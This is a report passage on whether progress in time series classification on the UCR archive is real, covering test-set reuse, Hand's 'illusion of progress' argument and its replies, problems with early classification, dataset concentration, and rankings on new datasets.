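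The calculation leaves out several things, some of which would make the effect smaller and some larger. Real variants of a method share most of their design and tend to get the same series wrong, so they are not independent. If the chance errors of any two variants have a correlation of 0.75, the 0.7-point effect falls by half. Even rival methods can behave alike. *A tale of two toolkits* reports that TS-CHIEF, another classifier that mixes several kinds of feature, has an average accuracy 0.25 points below HIVE-COTE's, and that the two classifiers' accuracies are highly correlated. Part of that correlation arises only because some datasets are hard for all methods.

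The datasets aren't independent either, which has the opposite effect. For example, three of them record different pressures in the bodies of the same 52 pigs. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) list splitting one set of recordings into several datasets among their concerns about the archive. If, because of such overlaps, the datasets together held only as much information as 32 independent ones, the 0.7 points would double.

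Tuning also goes on for many rounds, and a developer who keeps the best of ten variants, then the best of ten new versions of it, can accumulate more luck than in a single round. HIVE-COTE went through years of such choices, and Middlehurst and colleagues acknowledge a risk of "subconscious bias" in its design. So the 0.7 points indicates only the order of magnitude, and the true figure could be higher.

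Some developers have tried to limit the problem or measure it. *ROCKET* (2019) ranks methods separately on 40 "development" datasets and 45 "holdout" datasets. A method that ranks well because of tuning on the first group should rank lower on the second. *InceptionTime* (2019) concedes that designs might overfit the archive, especially neural networks, which have dozens of settings to adjust. It reports that replacing its network's best settings with the second-best ones hardly changed the network's average rank (p ≈ 0.71). That is good evidence against one lucky setting, but the test can't detect luck that both versions share, because both were scored on the same archive. Only results on new datasets can do that, and they come later in this report.

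### Winning some and losing some

Many papers report that a new method beats the baseline on some datasets, ties on others and loses on the rest. The inventors conclude that the method is valuable for certain kinds of problem. Dau, Keogh and colleagues (2018), in *UCR Time Series Classification Archive*, warn that this pattern is very easy to produce. Smoothing the data produces it, as does letting several neighbours vote instead of one, and so does FQT, with its 19 wins. They credit Gustavo Batista, a computer scientist who helped to build the archive, with pointing out that such a result is worthless unless one knows in advance which datasets the method will win on.

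Suppose a method is three points better than the baseline on half of all problems and three points worse on the other half. A user who can't tell the two halves apart gains nothing on average from it. A user who can always tell would use it only where it helps and gain 1.5 points on average. One who guesses right 70% of the time would gain 0.6 points. The benefit comes entirely from predicting where the method will help, and a table of wins and losses on test data does not show how to do that.

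Training data can give some indication of whether a method will help on a particular dataset. On LargeKitchenAppliances, which has 375 training series, the best warping window cuts the training error from 38% to 17%, and the test error falls from 51% to 21%. On BeetleFly, which has only 20 training series, the training error falls from 45% to 15%, but the test error rises. The curators recommend comparing predicted gains with actual ones on a Texas sharpshooter plot. Small training sets make a method less accurate and also make it harder to know whether to use it.

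Knowledge of the problem can also help. In the 2017 bake-off, general-purpose classifiers that ignore the order of the measurements did best on all seven datasets of food spectra, which record how a sample responds to different wavelengths of light. Bagnall and colleagues' explanation was that features in a spectrum stay at the same wavelengths, so a method that allows for shifts gains little. This finding is much more useful than a count of wins, because a chemist with new spectra can act on it. But the researchers offered the explanation after seeing the results, and all seven datasets came from one food research institute in Norwich, so spectra from another laboratory would be a better test of it.

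## The view that the archive omits the hard parts of real problems

Hu, Chen and Keogh argued in *Time Series Classification under More Realistic Assumptions* (2013) that most research on time series classification tests methods on problems easier than real ones, so even correctly measured scores can mislead. They objected to three common assumptions: that somebody can supply plenty of perfectly aligned examples, that all the examples have the same length, and that every series belongs to exactly one of the known classes. Their 2015 paper, *Classification of streaming time series under more realistic assumptions*, put more of the blame on the UCR archive and objected to a fourth assumption, that new series arrive at a steady rate. Heartbeats, for example, can arrive from 40 to 200 times a minute. Hu, Chen and Keogh expect real conditions to reduce the accuracy of every method by far more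 than the differences between rival methods.

GunPoint shows how much work can go into meeting these assumptions. Ratanamahatana and Keogh used a metronome to cue the actors and to start and stop the recording, so each series contains the whole action and nothing else. Dozens of papers report error rates below 10% on GunPoint. Security camera footage would not be cut to a single action in this way, and most of the people in it would be neither drawing a gun nor pointing a finger.

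### From a sensor stream to a row in the archive

A heart monitor produces a continuous stream of numbers. Before a hospital could use a typical archive method on it, somebody would have to turn the stream into rows. Each step of that conversion supplies information that a working system would have to extract automatically.

| Step | What it settles in advance |
|---|---|
| Record the signal | Which people and activities the data cover |
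| Remove faults and transitions | Which stretches are worth classifying |
| Cut out each event | Where the event begins and ends |
| Trim or stretch the events to one length | How long an event lasts |
| Label each event | That it belongs to one of the known classes |
| Z-normalise each series | The mean and spread of the whole series, including its end |
| Divide the series into training and test sets | How common each class is |

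These steps can be difficult even for a person. One of the heart recordings that Hu and colleagues used starts with a flat stretch from before anyone had plugged the machine in. If that stretch stays in the training data under the patient's name, the flat signal from any other patient's loose sensor will match it. Someone editing an hour of "walking" data has to decide whether to keep the moments when the walker waits at a crossing or answers the phone. Researchers usually do this cleaning before they release their data, and they can be criticized if they don't, as one team was when its published data had gaps where a battery had failed.

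Keogh makes much the same point to the archive's users in the briefing document by Dau and colleagues, calling the format "very contrived" and saying that putting real data into it is often "a much harder problem than classification itself". Keogh gives no measurements to support this, but has experience of the work. Keogh estimates that students and collaborators spent at least a thousand hours collecting, cleaning and annotating the datasets and computing baseline results.

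### When most of the signal belongs to no class

Cricket umpires use arm signals to tell the scorers what has happened. *Timage* (Wenninger, Bayerl and colleagues, 2019) describes the archive's three Cricket datasets as accelerometer data from actors performing these signals. Each of the twelve classes is one signal. On CricketX, 1-NN with DTW and a tuned window labels 77% of the test series correctly.

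Each of those test series contains a signal, but Dau and colleagues point out that the umpire isn't making one for perhaps 99% of a real match. A classifier trained only on the twelve signals will still label every stretch of the match as one of them. Even if it kept its 77% accuracy on the real signals, its labels would be right less than 1% of the time.

A practical system therefore needs a thirteenth class for "not a sign". This class would be hard to learn because it would have to cover everything else an umpire does, and it would be far larger than the other twelve. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 equal stretches of a match contain a signal. If a system detects 95 of the 100 but also mistakes 5% of the other 9,900 stretches for signals, it reports 495 false signals, and only 16% of its reports are right. For half of its reports to be right, it would have to mistake fewer than 1% of the stretches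 without a signal.

### Tests on continuous recordings

Hu and colleagues built a classifier that needs only rough labels, such as "this ten-minute recording is mostly walking". It stores the most useful stretches of the training recordings in what they call a data dictionary. To choose them, the program takes random stretches and finds the closest match to each, both in recordings of the same class and in recordings of other classes. It adds points to the parts of the recordings that lead to correct matches and subtracts points from the parts that mislead. The program stores the best-scoring stretch, then repeats the process with the cases it still misclassifies using the dictionary.

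The program gives a new stretch of data the label of its nearest neighbour in the dictionary, or "other" if that neighbour is too far away. The cut-off for heartbeats came from comparing the distances of correctly classified heartbeats with those of hand gestures, which should match nothing. It is the distance at which wrongly rejecting a heartbeat and wrongly accepting a gesture were equally common.

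They also tried a distance that first lengthens or shortens a series, by up to 15% for walking and 25% for heartbeats, so that a brisk walk can match a slower one. The table gives error rates, except in the last column, which gives the share of test stretches that the program assigned to "other".

| Recordings | Summary features and a decision tree | 1-NN, all training data | 1-NN, dictionary | Dictionary and rescaling | Assigned to "other" |
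|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activities, 8 people | 36.4% | 22.1% | 15.2% | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Daily activities, 20 people | 31.4% | 23.7% | 15.2% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Heartbeats, 15 patients | – | 10.2% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

The dictionaries held between 3.8% and 8.3% of the training data. Discarding the rest cut errors by at least a quarter, and rescaling removed roughly half of the remaining errors. The classifier was 1-NN throughout, so the improvement came from choosing better examples and allowing for differences in speed. On the physical activities, the error rate fell by 13.6 points, about the same as HIVE-COTE 2's average lead over 1-NN DTW on the archive.

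These results show that preparing the data can matter as much as choosing the method. They don't show how far an archive score would fall on a real stream, because Hu and colleagues did not run one method on both edited and unedited versions of the same recordings. HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra did not exist yet and might also have done well with a good dictionary. The recordings were also much easier than a cricket match, since nearly all the material belonged to a known class. Hu and colleagues could not score the rejections, because each label described a whole recording. For the physical activities, they looked at 100 rejected stretches and were confident that the program had rejected them correctly.

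### Deciding before the series has finished

Early classification means classifying a time series before all of it has arrived. For instance, a car that recognised the start of a crash could tighten the seatbelts in time. Researchers have published dozens of papers on this, mostly using data in the UCR format, and many report high accuracy. Wu (2024), in *Problems with Problems in Data Mining*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Keogh, argues that none of the current methods is likely to work in a real setting.

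Wu imagines a program that learns to tell the spoken words "cat" and "dog" apart. If somebody has cut the words out in advance, the program can decide after the first sounds. In running speech, it would also respond to "Cathy", "catechism" and "dogmatic". It could wait for the rest of the word and correct its answer, but then it would no longer be classifying early. Short patterns also occur on their own, so a program meant to detect "lightweight" would also encounter "light". Unrelated events can also look alike, just as "flower" and "flour" sound alike.

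To check that such lookalikes occur in numerical data, Wu picked two series at random from GunPoint and searched for their nearest matches in an hour of eye movements, eight hours of insect behaviour and a computer-generated random walk. Each search found a segment that matched one of the gestures much more closely than another example of the same gesture did. A long enough search will nearly always find a close match, so this experiment shows that lookalikes exist but not how often they would cause a false alarm.

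Wu's strongest evidence concerns z-normalisation. For example, the raw series (2, 2, 2, 6) and (2, 2, 2, −2) share their first three values, so nobody could tell them apart until the last value arrives. The first has a mean of 3 and the second a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of about 1.73, so after normalisation the first starts at −0.58 and the second at +0.58. A program that reads the normalised data can tell them apart from the first value, because that value already depends on the last one.

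Wu tested how much early classifiers rely on this by adding a random amount between −1 and 1 to each normalised test series in GunPoint. This is about the same as tilting the camera up or down by 1.9 degrees. Six early classifiers scored between 86.7% and 95.3% on the original data, but only between 58.7% and 71.3% on the shifted data. GunPoint has two classes, so guessing is right about half the time. The classifier that was most accurate on the original data became the least accurate. TEASER, a later method, avoids the problem because Wu and colleagues warned its developers about it before publication.

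Even a correct early classification may be of little use. Wu discusses a paper whose method classified abnormal heartbeats after seeing 64% of each beat. A beat lasts about half a second, so a doctor would be alerted 0.18 seconds sooner, with a 17% chance that the alarm was false.

The normalisation problem does not affect methods that wait for the whole series, because they can normalise it first, and the shift then makes no difference. Wu also writes that ordinary time series classification has hundreds of commercial and scientific applications, but knows of no early classifier that anyone has put to use. Early classification is therefore a clear case of an illusion of progress that the archive's format helped to create, but it does not follow that the rest of the field has the same problem.

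### Hand's argument about classifiers in general

Hu, Chen and Wu all worked in Keogh's laboratory. The statistician David Hand had already made a broader version of the argument, about classifiers for any kind of data, in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). He claimed that simple methods achieve most of the possible gain, and that the small remaining gain often disappears in practice because the problem changes or its labels are uncertain.

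Hand took ten random datasets and compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with straight boundaries, with the best published result for each. The comparison uses three error rates: m₀ for always guessing the most common class, m_L for the linear method and m_T for the best method. The linear method's share of the possible gain is then

(m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

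On the Segmentation dataset, the three error rates are 76.0%, 8.3% and 1.4%, so the linear method achieves 67.7 of the possible 74.6 percentage points of error reduction, or 91%. Across the ten datasets, its share ranged from 85% to 100%.

A small model shows why later improvements tend to be smaller. Suppose that every measurement has a correlation of τ with the quantity to predict and a correlation of ρ with every other measurement. Hand's formula for the variance that d measurements leave unexplained simplifies to

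V(d) = 1 − dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If τ and ρ are both 0.5, the first measurement explains 25% of the variance. The second adds 8.3 percentage points, the third 4.2 and the fourth 2.5, because each mostly repeats information from the earlier ones.

Hand then used records of personal loans from a large British bank to show how one method's advantage over another can shrink over time. Hand trained the linear method and a more complicated decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, and tested both on the other half and on later customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its advantage began to shrink at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank would not have had all the outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, and could not have built the tree, until about the time its advantage began to shrink.

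The definition of a label can also change. Lenders commonly treat a customer as having defaulted once they are three months behind, but they might prefer four months if the economy changed. A model that fits the three-month definition very closely may then have learned details that no longer matter.

On the UCR archive, the simple baseline seems to achieve a smaller share of the gain than Hand found, which leaves more for newer methods to add. If always guessing the most common class would be wrong 50% to 70% of the time on average, then based on the error rates in the 2024 bake-off, 1-NN DTW achieves 65% to 77% of HIVE-COTE 2's improvement over that guess. These figures don't measure how much of the newer methods' advantage would remain if the patients, machines or sensors changed.

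### The replies to Hand

In *Comment*, one of several replies printed with Hand's paper, Friedman (2006) accepted most of Hand's premises but rejected the conclusion. The linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the ten datasets, and nearly six times as many on Segmentation. Friedman argued that if one program for reading postcodes makes twice as many mistakes as another, the post office pays twice as much to deal with the misdirected mail, even though both programs are much better than guessing.

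Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed that this was a sensible way to judge a postcode reader, because handwriting on envelopes probably changes slowly. Where conditions change quickly, as in lending, Hand would put little trust even in a tenfold cut in the error rate, from 0.001 to 0.0001. Hand also conceded that there had been substantial advances, and claimed only that people had exaggerated their practical impact.

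The replies also questioned whether later gains must be small. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, mostly supported Hand with results for very small decision trees on 15 datasets. But on four of them, adding a second level to the tree raised accuracy by more than adding the first had. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, constructed an example in which one measurement explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three 24% and all four 100%. Stine argued that invented examples can support either side, and that Hand needed more real cases in which complicated models had failed.

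Stine did have an example of changing conditions, from helping a company predict which job applicants would succeed. Stine had to wait two years to find out which employees did. By then the economy had changed, different people were applying, and the company had rearranged its application form because of the model's findings. The model disappointed, but Stine doubted that any other model would have coped, so the example is a poor argument for simple methods in particular.

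In *Comment*, Gayler (2006), who worked in credit scoring, gave further support to Hand's preference for simple methods. Lenders still mostly used simple regression models, even though better predictions are worth a great deal of money to them and other lenders would soon copy a better technique. Gayler argued that lenders choose models they expect to remain stable, because the oldest data are often three years old when a model goes into service and the model may then run for another three years or more. Stability is another reason people outside the field might stay with nearest neighbour, besides not knowing how to use the newer methods.

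Friedman replied that old methods have no special protection against change. Most modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and a user who expects conditions to change can turn it down. Hand agreed but said that users often don't know how far to turn it. Both agreed that getting representative training data generally matters more than choosing a classifier. The archive can't be used to test how well researchers get such data, because it gives everyone the same training data.

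### The curators' defence

Dau and colleagues responded to criticisms, including Hu's, when they introduced the 2018 release. They called the complaint that the datasets do not reflect real-world problems "somewhat warranted" and said they had used what they could get. Many datasets reflect Bagnall's interests or Keogh's, which include insects and astronomy. Others came from images because a scanner or camera was cheap, whereas the group had no access to a brain scanner. The curators avoided data that raised privacy problems, and few of the researchers they wrote to for data agreed to share it. They also admitted that they had documented the datasets' origins poorly, a problem that Swelam and colleagues examined in a 2026 audit.

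These are good reasons for the curators' choices, but they don't make the datasets more representative. The curators' defence of z-normalisation, that it guards against accidents of filming, is stronger. Wu's experiment supports it, because the early classifiers failed when the height of the curve changed slightly.

The 2018 release also added datasets whose series differ in length, which addresses one of Hu's objections. But somebody still has to cut out each series and assign it to a known class. The 2024 bake-off's main comparison left these datasets out, so its rankings do not show how well the methods handle them.

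## Why researchers keep publishing on the same archive

In the briefing document by Dau and colleagues, Keogh writes that the one regret about creating the UCR archive is that some authors treat a higher score as reason enough for a paper. Keogh isn't convinced that it is, unless the improvement is very significant or the technique is novel enough to be interesting in its own right. Keogh doesn't say how many papers offer only a higher score. Most people who downloaded the 2018 release have probably seen the remark, because it is on the page that explains how to find the password for the data.

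### Costs and rewards for an author

The archive makes it easy to test a new method. The data are free and come with error rates for Euclidean distance and DTW. The briefing document includes a short program that runs 1-NN on one dataset. A researcher changes two lines to try another dataset, or one line to try a new distance measure. Reviewers are likely to recognise the data, since more than a thousand papers have used GunPoint alone. The curators, Dau and colleagues, advise using a significance threshold of 0.05 or lower "to satisfy reviewers".

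Someone who wants to use new data has to find a source, get permission, clean the recordings and label them. Keogh estimates that at least a thousand hours of work went into the archive's data, or about 25 weeks at full time. That averages only eight hours for each of the 128 datasets, but other groups had already collected many of them, so the average is a poor guide to how long it takes to build one from nothing. GunPoint needed a camera and two actors. A hospital dataset, with its privacy rules and expert labels, could easily take months, though the curators give no figure.

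Making data for other researchers does not always earn credit. By the autumn of 2018, the archive had about 850 citations, but the curators estimated that perhaps twice as many papers had used some of its data without acknowledging it. Keogh was "somewhat bemused" that many of these papers included thanks to funding agencies, people who had lent computing time and friends who had given feedback, but not to the people who had made the data.

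Other parts of AI may now reward researchers more for making benchmarks. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), the share of papers that present benchmarks rose from 10.07% in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025, although the data for 2025 were incomplete. But other researchers may still ignore a published dataset, even one that has won a prize. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of 204 papers that analyse data about students, found that researchers had used two winners of a dataset prize six times each and another only once.

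Complicated methods may also be easier to publish than simple fixes. Dau and colleagues think that an hour spent improving 1-NN, perhaps by choosing the warping window more carefully or letting several neighbours vote, could raise its accuracy on at least several datasets. When a quick fix such as smoothing works as well as a complex method, they consider it the better choice, "only less publishable". This is a judgement from experience, and they offer no data on rejected papers to support it. Lipton and Steinhardt seem to share their concern. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), they urge reviewers to prefer a paper that reports one simple idea and two negative results to one that gets the same improvement by combining three ideas without an ablation.

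There are exceptions. Li and colleagues published their finding that wavelets were not significantly better than smoothing. QUANT is simple and less accurate than the leading methods, but the 2024 bake-off included it, and its speed impressed the organisers.

The bake-offs produce the field's best-known ranking, which gives authors another reason to use the archive. Middlehurst and colleagues admitted a new method only if its code was available and a good conference or journal had published either it or the method it extended. Its inventors also had to have tested it on a release of the UCR archive or the related University of East Anglia collection, or on part of one with reasons for leaving out the rest. The organisers considered these datasets a fair basis for comparison because the inventors of every method had used them to support it. But a method tested only on hospital recordings could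 not enter, however well it worked there. The rule's effect on which datasets authors choose is an inference.

### The pledge and the appeals for data

The curators have tried to change how people use the archive. From about 2006 to 2011, they relied on the informal pledge to test on every dataset, but some users broke it. Dau and colleagues don't say how many did so or mention any penalty. They suspect some of these users of hiding the breach by not citing the archive, but attribute most missing citations to carelessness.

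The curators protected the 2018 release with a password. To unlock the data, users have to fill in a blank in a sentence from the accompanying paper about why anyone would use the archive and not acknowledge it. Users who look for the sentence will find the paper that contains the advice on fair testing, though the curators recognise that everyone is free to ignore it. The bake-off's entry rule may be more effective than either measure. It has much the same requirement as the pledge, full testing or a good reason for less, but researchers who meet it get a place in the ranking.

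The archive's curators have always accepted any donated dataset, but they describe offers as "surprisingly rare". Few authors agreed to share data even when asked, although the curators thought authors were becoming more willing as journals and conferences encouraged reproducible research.

In January 2018, the archive's curators asked about forty of the field's most active researchers what they wanted in the new archive. The researchers asked for longer series, series of varying length, series that record several variables at once, and better information about where the data came from. François Petitjean of Monash University most wanted larger datasets, and suggested that the field move towards millions of examples. The curators met some of these wishes but thought it inappropriate to meet them all themselves, because "this monopoly might bias the direction of research" towards their own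 interests and skills.

New data were still scarce when Middlehurst and colleagues gathered 30 additional datasets for the 2024 bake-off. Fifteen were existing archive datasets in which the team had fixed gaps or unequal series lengths. Four came from a collection designed for predicting numbers instead of classes, and only 11 were completely new to the archive.

### Concentration across machine learning

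Researchers in many other fields also rely on a few familiar datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this using Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and researchers at Facebook recorded which datasets each paper used. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks, such as image generation. It follows the trend from 2015 to 2020.

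For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and close to 1 if nearly all the use goes to a single dataset. If a task has n datasets and papers use dataset i a total of xᵢ times, with an average of x̄ uses per dataset, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

For example, suppose papers use four datasets 7, 1, 1 and 1 times. The differences between all pairs, counted in both directions, add up to 36, and the average number of uses is 2.5, so G is 36/80, or 0.45. The researchers multiply by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples, which gives 0.60, also the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in language processing, where even its direction depended on the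 statistical model.

A lack of new datasets does not seem to be the cause. In the median task, researchers had made 62.5% of the datasets specifically for that task, but datasets made for other tasks accounted for 57.8% of the use. Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that account for more than half of all use. Koch and colleagues suspect that popular datasets attract more use because a result on a famous dataset looks more credible, even when another dataset would suit the problem better. But they also see valid reasons for concentration. Researchers need to work on a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is good, and few institutions can afford to build a large one.

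Other studies have also found research concentrated on a small share of datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 5% of computer vision datasets appear in as many papers as the other 95%. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) covers 517 papers on systems that recommend products or films. Those papers used 270 datasets a total of 1,497 times, and a few of the datasets dominated.

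The Gini coefficient would be misleading for the UCR archive. If every paper tested on all 128 datasets, as the curators ask, the datasets would be used equally and the coefficient would be 0, even though the whole field depended on one archive. The finding about institutions is a closer parallel, since the curators admit that the archive leans towards the interests of Keogh and Bagnall.

### Claims to the best score

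It is harder to measure whether a top score helps an author get published. Oh (2026), in *Position*, searched the abstracts of papers accepted at six major AI conferences for "state of the art" and its variants. In 2025, 29% of abstracts across the six conferences used one of these phrases, down from 33% in 2021. The 2025 share ranged from 19.7% at ACL, a language processing conference, to 41.2% at CVPR, a computer vision conference.

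Oh argues that the pressure to publish rewards bold claims and disadvantages authors who hedge. Reviewers also routinely ask for comparisons with the best existing methods, even when authors describe their own modestly. But Oh's counts leave out rejected papers, so they can't show that the phrase helps a paper get accepted. If 29% of rejected abstracts also contained it, there would be no sign that it had helped. Also, none of the six conferences specialises in time series. For the UCR archive, the evidence that a higher score can get a paper published therefore comes mostly from the archive's curators, who know the field well but have not counted how often this happens.

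### The benefits of a shared archive

Researchers also have good scientific reasons to use the same data. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a field with no agreed benchmark. It reviews 152 papers on models that learn from satellite images and that others can then adapt to tasks such as mapping crops or floods. Those papers used 401 different benchmarks, and 35% of the papers that reported benchmark results used none of the ten most popular. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

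Even papers that tested the same model on the same benchmark sometimes disagreed. The model CROMA scored 30.1 out of 100 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations. Corley and colleagues found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for the same model, benchmark and type of test. The median difference was 0.1 points, but in 47 cases the results differed by five points or more. Corley and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which model is best.

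The Gini coefficient in this fragmented field was 0.51, close to the median of 0.60 that Koch and colleagues found. So researchers can use some datasets much more than others and still share too few to compare their methods.

The UCR archive avoids much of this confusion because its default split is fixed. It also lets people without money, instruments or hospital contacts test their ideas on a wide range of data. Shared data makes false claims easier to expose too. The organisers of the 2017 bake-off could identify weak methods because they had a large set of common datasets to rerun them on.

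A trusted benchmark can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that there was "a lot of stigma" around deep learning. Minds began to change only after striking results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, also link benchmarking to the rise of deep learning, but they think the field's focus on ever-larger models has hindered progress on explaining models, preventing harm and saving energy.

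Wilson would like researchers to keep using benchmarks but to move to new ones. In time series classification, that would require more people to donate data and enough researchers to switch to it. Getting researchers to switch may be harder, since Koch and colleagues found that they often pass over new datasets made for their own task and use established ones made for other tasks.

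## Do the rankings hold on new and larger datasets?

The 2024 bake-off added 30 datasets to check whether the newer methods led because they had overfitted to the archive. Two later collections allow further checks on far larger datasets (MONSTER) and on series that record several variables at once (Multiverse).

### The 30 additional datasets

Middlehurst and colleagues ran the best method of each of their eight types on the 30 new datasets. They report in the abstract that HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiROCKET+Hydra were significantly better than the rest on both the old and the new problems. The detailed results are weaker. On the 30 new datasets alone, the top group also includes the shapelet method RDST, QUANT, and FreshPRINCE, which feeds tsfresh features to a Rotation Forest. The two leaders are significantly better than the other six only when the new datasets are pooled with the 112 old ones,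 which make up most of the combined set.

Some of this loss of significance would happen even if the methods' relative performance had not changed, because there are fewer datasets. HIVE-COTE 2 beat QUANT on 80 of the 112 datasets and lost on 26. At the same rate, it would win on about 21 of the 30 and lose on seven. A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives a p-value of about 0.013 for that result. But comparing eight methods means testing 28 pairs, and with that many tests, Holm's correction can require a p-value below 0.002.

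Sample size is a less convincing explanation for FreshPRINCE's result. On the 112 datasets, FreshPRINCE had the second-lowest average accuracy of the eight, and HIVE-COTE 2 beat it by 92 wins to 18. At the same rate, HIVE-COTE 2 would win on about 25 of 30 datasets and lose on five, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. So either the new data suit FreshPRINCE better or HIVE-COTE 2 had benefited from years of development on the old data. The new datasets lean towards sensor and motion data, whereas image outlines were the largest group among the old ones. Middlehurst and colleagues mention the small sample, the kind of data and a bias in algorithm design as possible reasons, but don't choose between them.

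The large gap between the best and worst methods hardly changed on the 30 datasets, although the best average accuracy fell by almost seven points. The published results cover nine classifiers, with average accuracies from 69.9% to 82.4% and the top five within 1.4 points of each other. If the DTW baseline is the weakest here too, the best method leads it by 12.5 points, compared with 13.5 on the 112 datasets.

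### How new the datasets are

The table shows where the 30 datasets came from and how the organisers changed them.

| Origin | Datasets | What the organisers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Archive datasets with series of unequal length | 11 | Padded each series with its mean plus slight noise |
| Archive datasets with missing values | 4 | Deleted the affected series, 5% to 15% of each dataset |
| Problems of predicting a number | 4 | Cut the range of numbers into classes at hand-picked points |
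| New to the archive | 11 | Put them into the archive's format |

The first 15 datasets had been public since 2018, so designers could have tested on them, although the usual comparison on 112 datasets left them out. Results on the 11 new datasets are better evidence that tuning doesn't explain the rankings. The new datasets include starlight recorded by NASA's Kepler mission, the sounds of tools, and temperatures from a 3D printer making a steel block that may contain holes.

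Even these 11 datasets are not all independent. Two come from the same model of printer, and three come from a smartphone fixed inside a vehicle to record the road surface. Judging by their names, the 30 datasets fall into about 18 families.

All 30 datasets also come in the archive's format, with equal lengths and one known class for each series. The organisers padded some of them to make the lengths equal. The methods still beat DTW on these datasets, which suggests that their lead in the archive isn't mainly due to overfitting, but it doesn't show that they would work on less tidy data.

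### How far a reused test set can mislead

Statisticians can put a limit on the damage from reusing a test set, if researchers fix their methods before seeing any scores. Suppose they test k methods on n independent test series. With probability at least 1 − δ, no measured accuracy differs from the true one by more than

ε = √[ln(2k/δ) / (2n)]

The number of methods appears inside a logarithm, so testing more of them raises the limit slowly. On GunPoint's 150 test series, with δ = 0.05, the limit is 11 percentage points for one method and 19 for a thousand.

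The formula no longer applies if researchers look at one score before designing the next method. They can then exploit the test set much faster, even without learning anything about the problem. For instance, someone could label all the test series in a two-class dataset by tossing a coin, then check the score. If fewer than half the labels are right, reversing all of them gives a score above 50%. After doing this k times, the person lets the k sets of labels vote on each series. When k is much smaller than n, the vote's accuracy exceeds 50% by about

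√(k/n) / π

Each set of guesses matches the true labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. But on new data, the procedure would be right only half the time.

The table gives the results in percentage points. The last column uses the exact version of the second formula and treats every test set as if it had two classes. LenDB is a MONSTER dataset of earthquake recordings.

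| Test set | Size | Limit for one method | Limit for 1,000 fixed methods | False gain from 50 rounds of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeetleFly | 20 | 30 | 51 | 40 |
| GunPoint | 150 | 11 | 19 | 18 |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A fifth of LenDB | 249,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The archive's small test sets therefore offer very little protection, and because the test labels are public, researchers can check their methods against them as often as they like. Averaging over many datasets helps, as shown by the earlier calculation, which gave an overstatement of about 0.7 points. But these formulas only describe what could go wrong, since they treat methods as random guesses and researchers don't design methods that way.

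### ImageNet and Kaggle

Researchers in other parts of machine learning have measured how much harm reusing benchmarks did. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs for a benchmark that researchers had used for almost a decade, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs.

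However, the order of the classifiers barely changed, and gains on the old test set came with somewhat larger gains on the new one. If the later classifiers had scored higher by fitting the old test set, their lead should have shrunk on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that all the classifiers scored lower because the new photographs were slightly harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. Contestants could submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data. The organisers used a separate part only once, to decide the final ranking. The two sets of scores were usually close, with little evidence of substantial overfitting. Even the scores held up here, probably because Kaggle's organisers normally split one collection of data, while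 Recht and colleagues had to collect new test data.

On the 30 additional time series datasets, as in the ImageNet study, the best average accuracy fell but its lead over the weakest method's largely remained. This is a looser test because the datasets are new problems rather than new examples of the old ones. There is no reason to expect average accuracy on detecting faults in printed steel to match the average on leaf outlines. The closest equivalent of the ImageNet study would be to collect new examples for every dataset in the archive, such as by filming new actors for GunPoint and tracing new beetles and flies for BeetleFly.

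### Why an order can outlast the scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) acknowledges the usual criticisms, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks and that results often transfer badly to the real world. But according to Agenda Bookshop's description of the book, Hardt finds that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not its evaluation of any one model. Hardt (2024) also discussed whether such rankings carry over to other data in a talk, *The emerging science of benchmarks*.

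Two earlier papers that Hardt co-wrote help explain how a ranking could survive so much reuse. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers agree with each other far more than their accuracies would imply. When two classifiers make mostly the same mistakes, an unlucky choice of test examples lowers both scores without changing their order. Only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong can change the order. If these make up a share q of n test examples, and the two classifiers are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly √(q/n).

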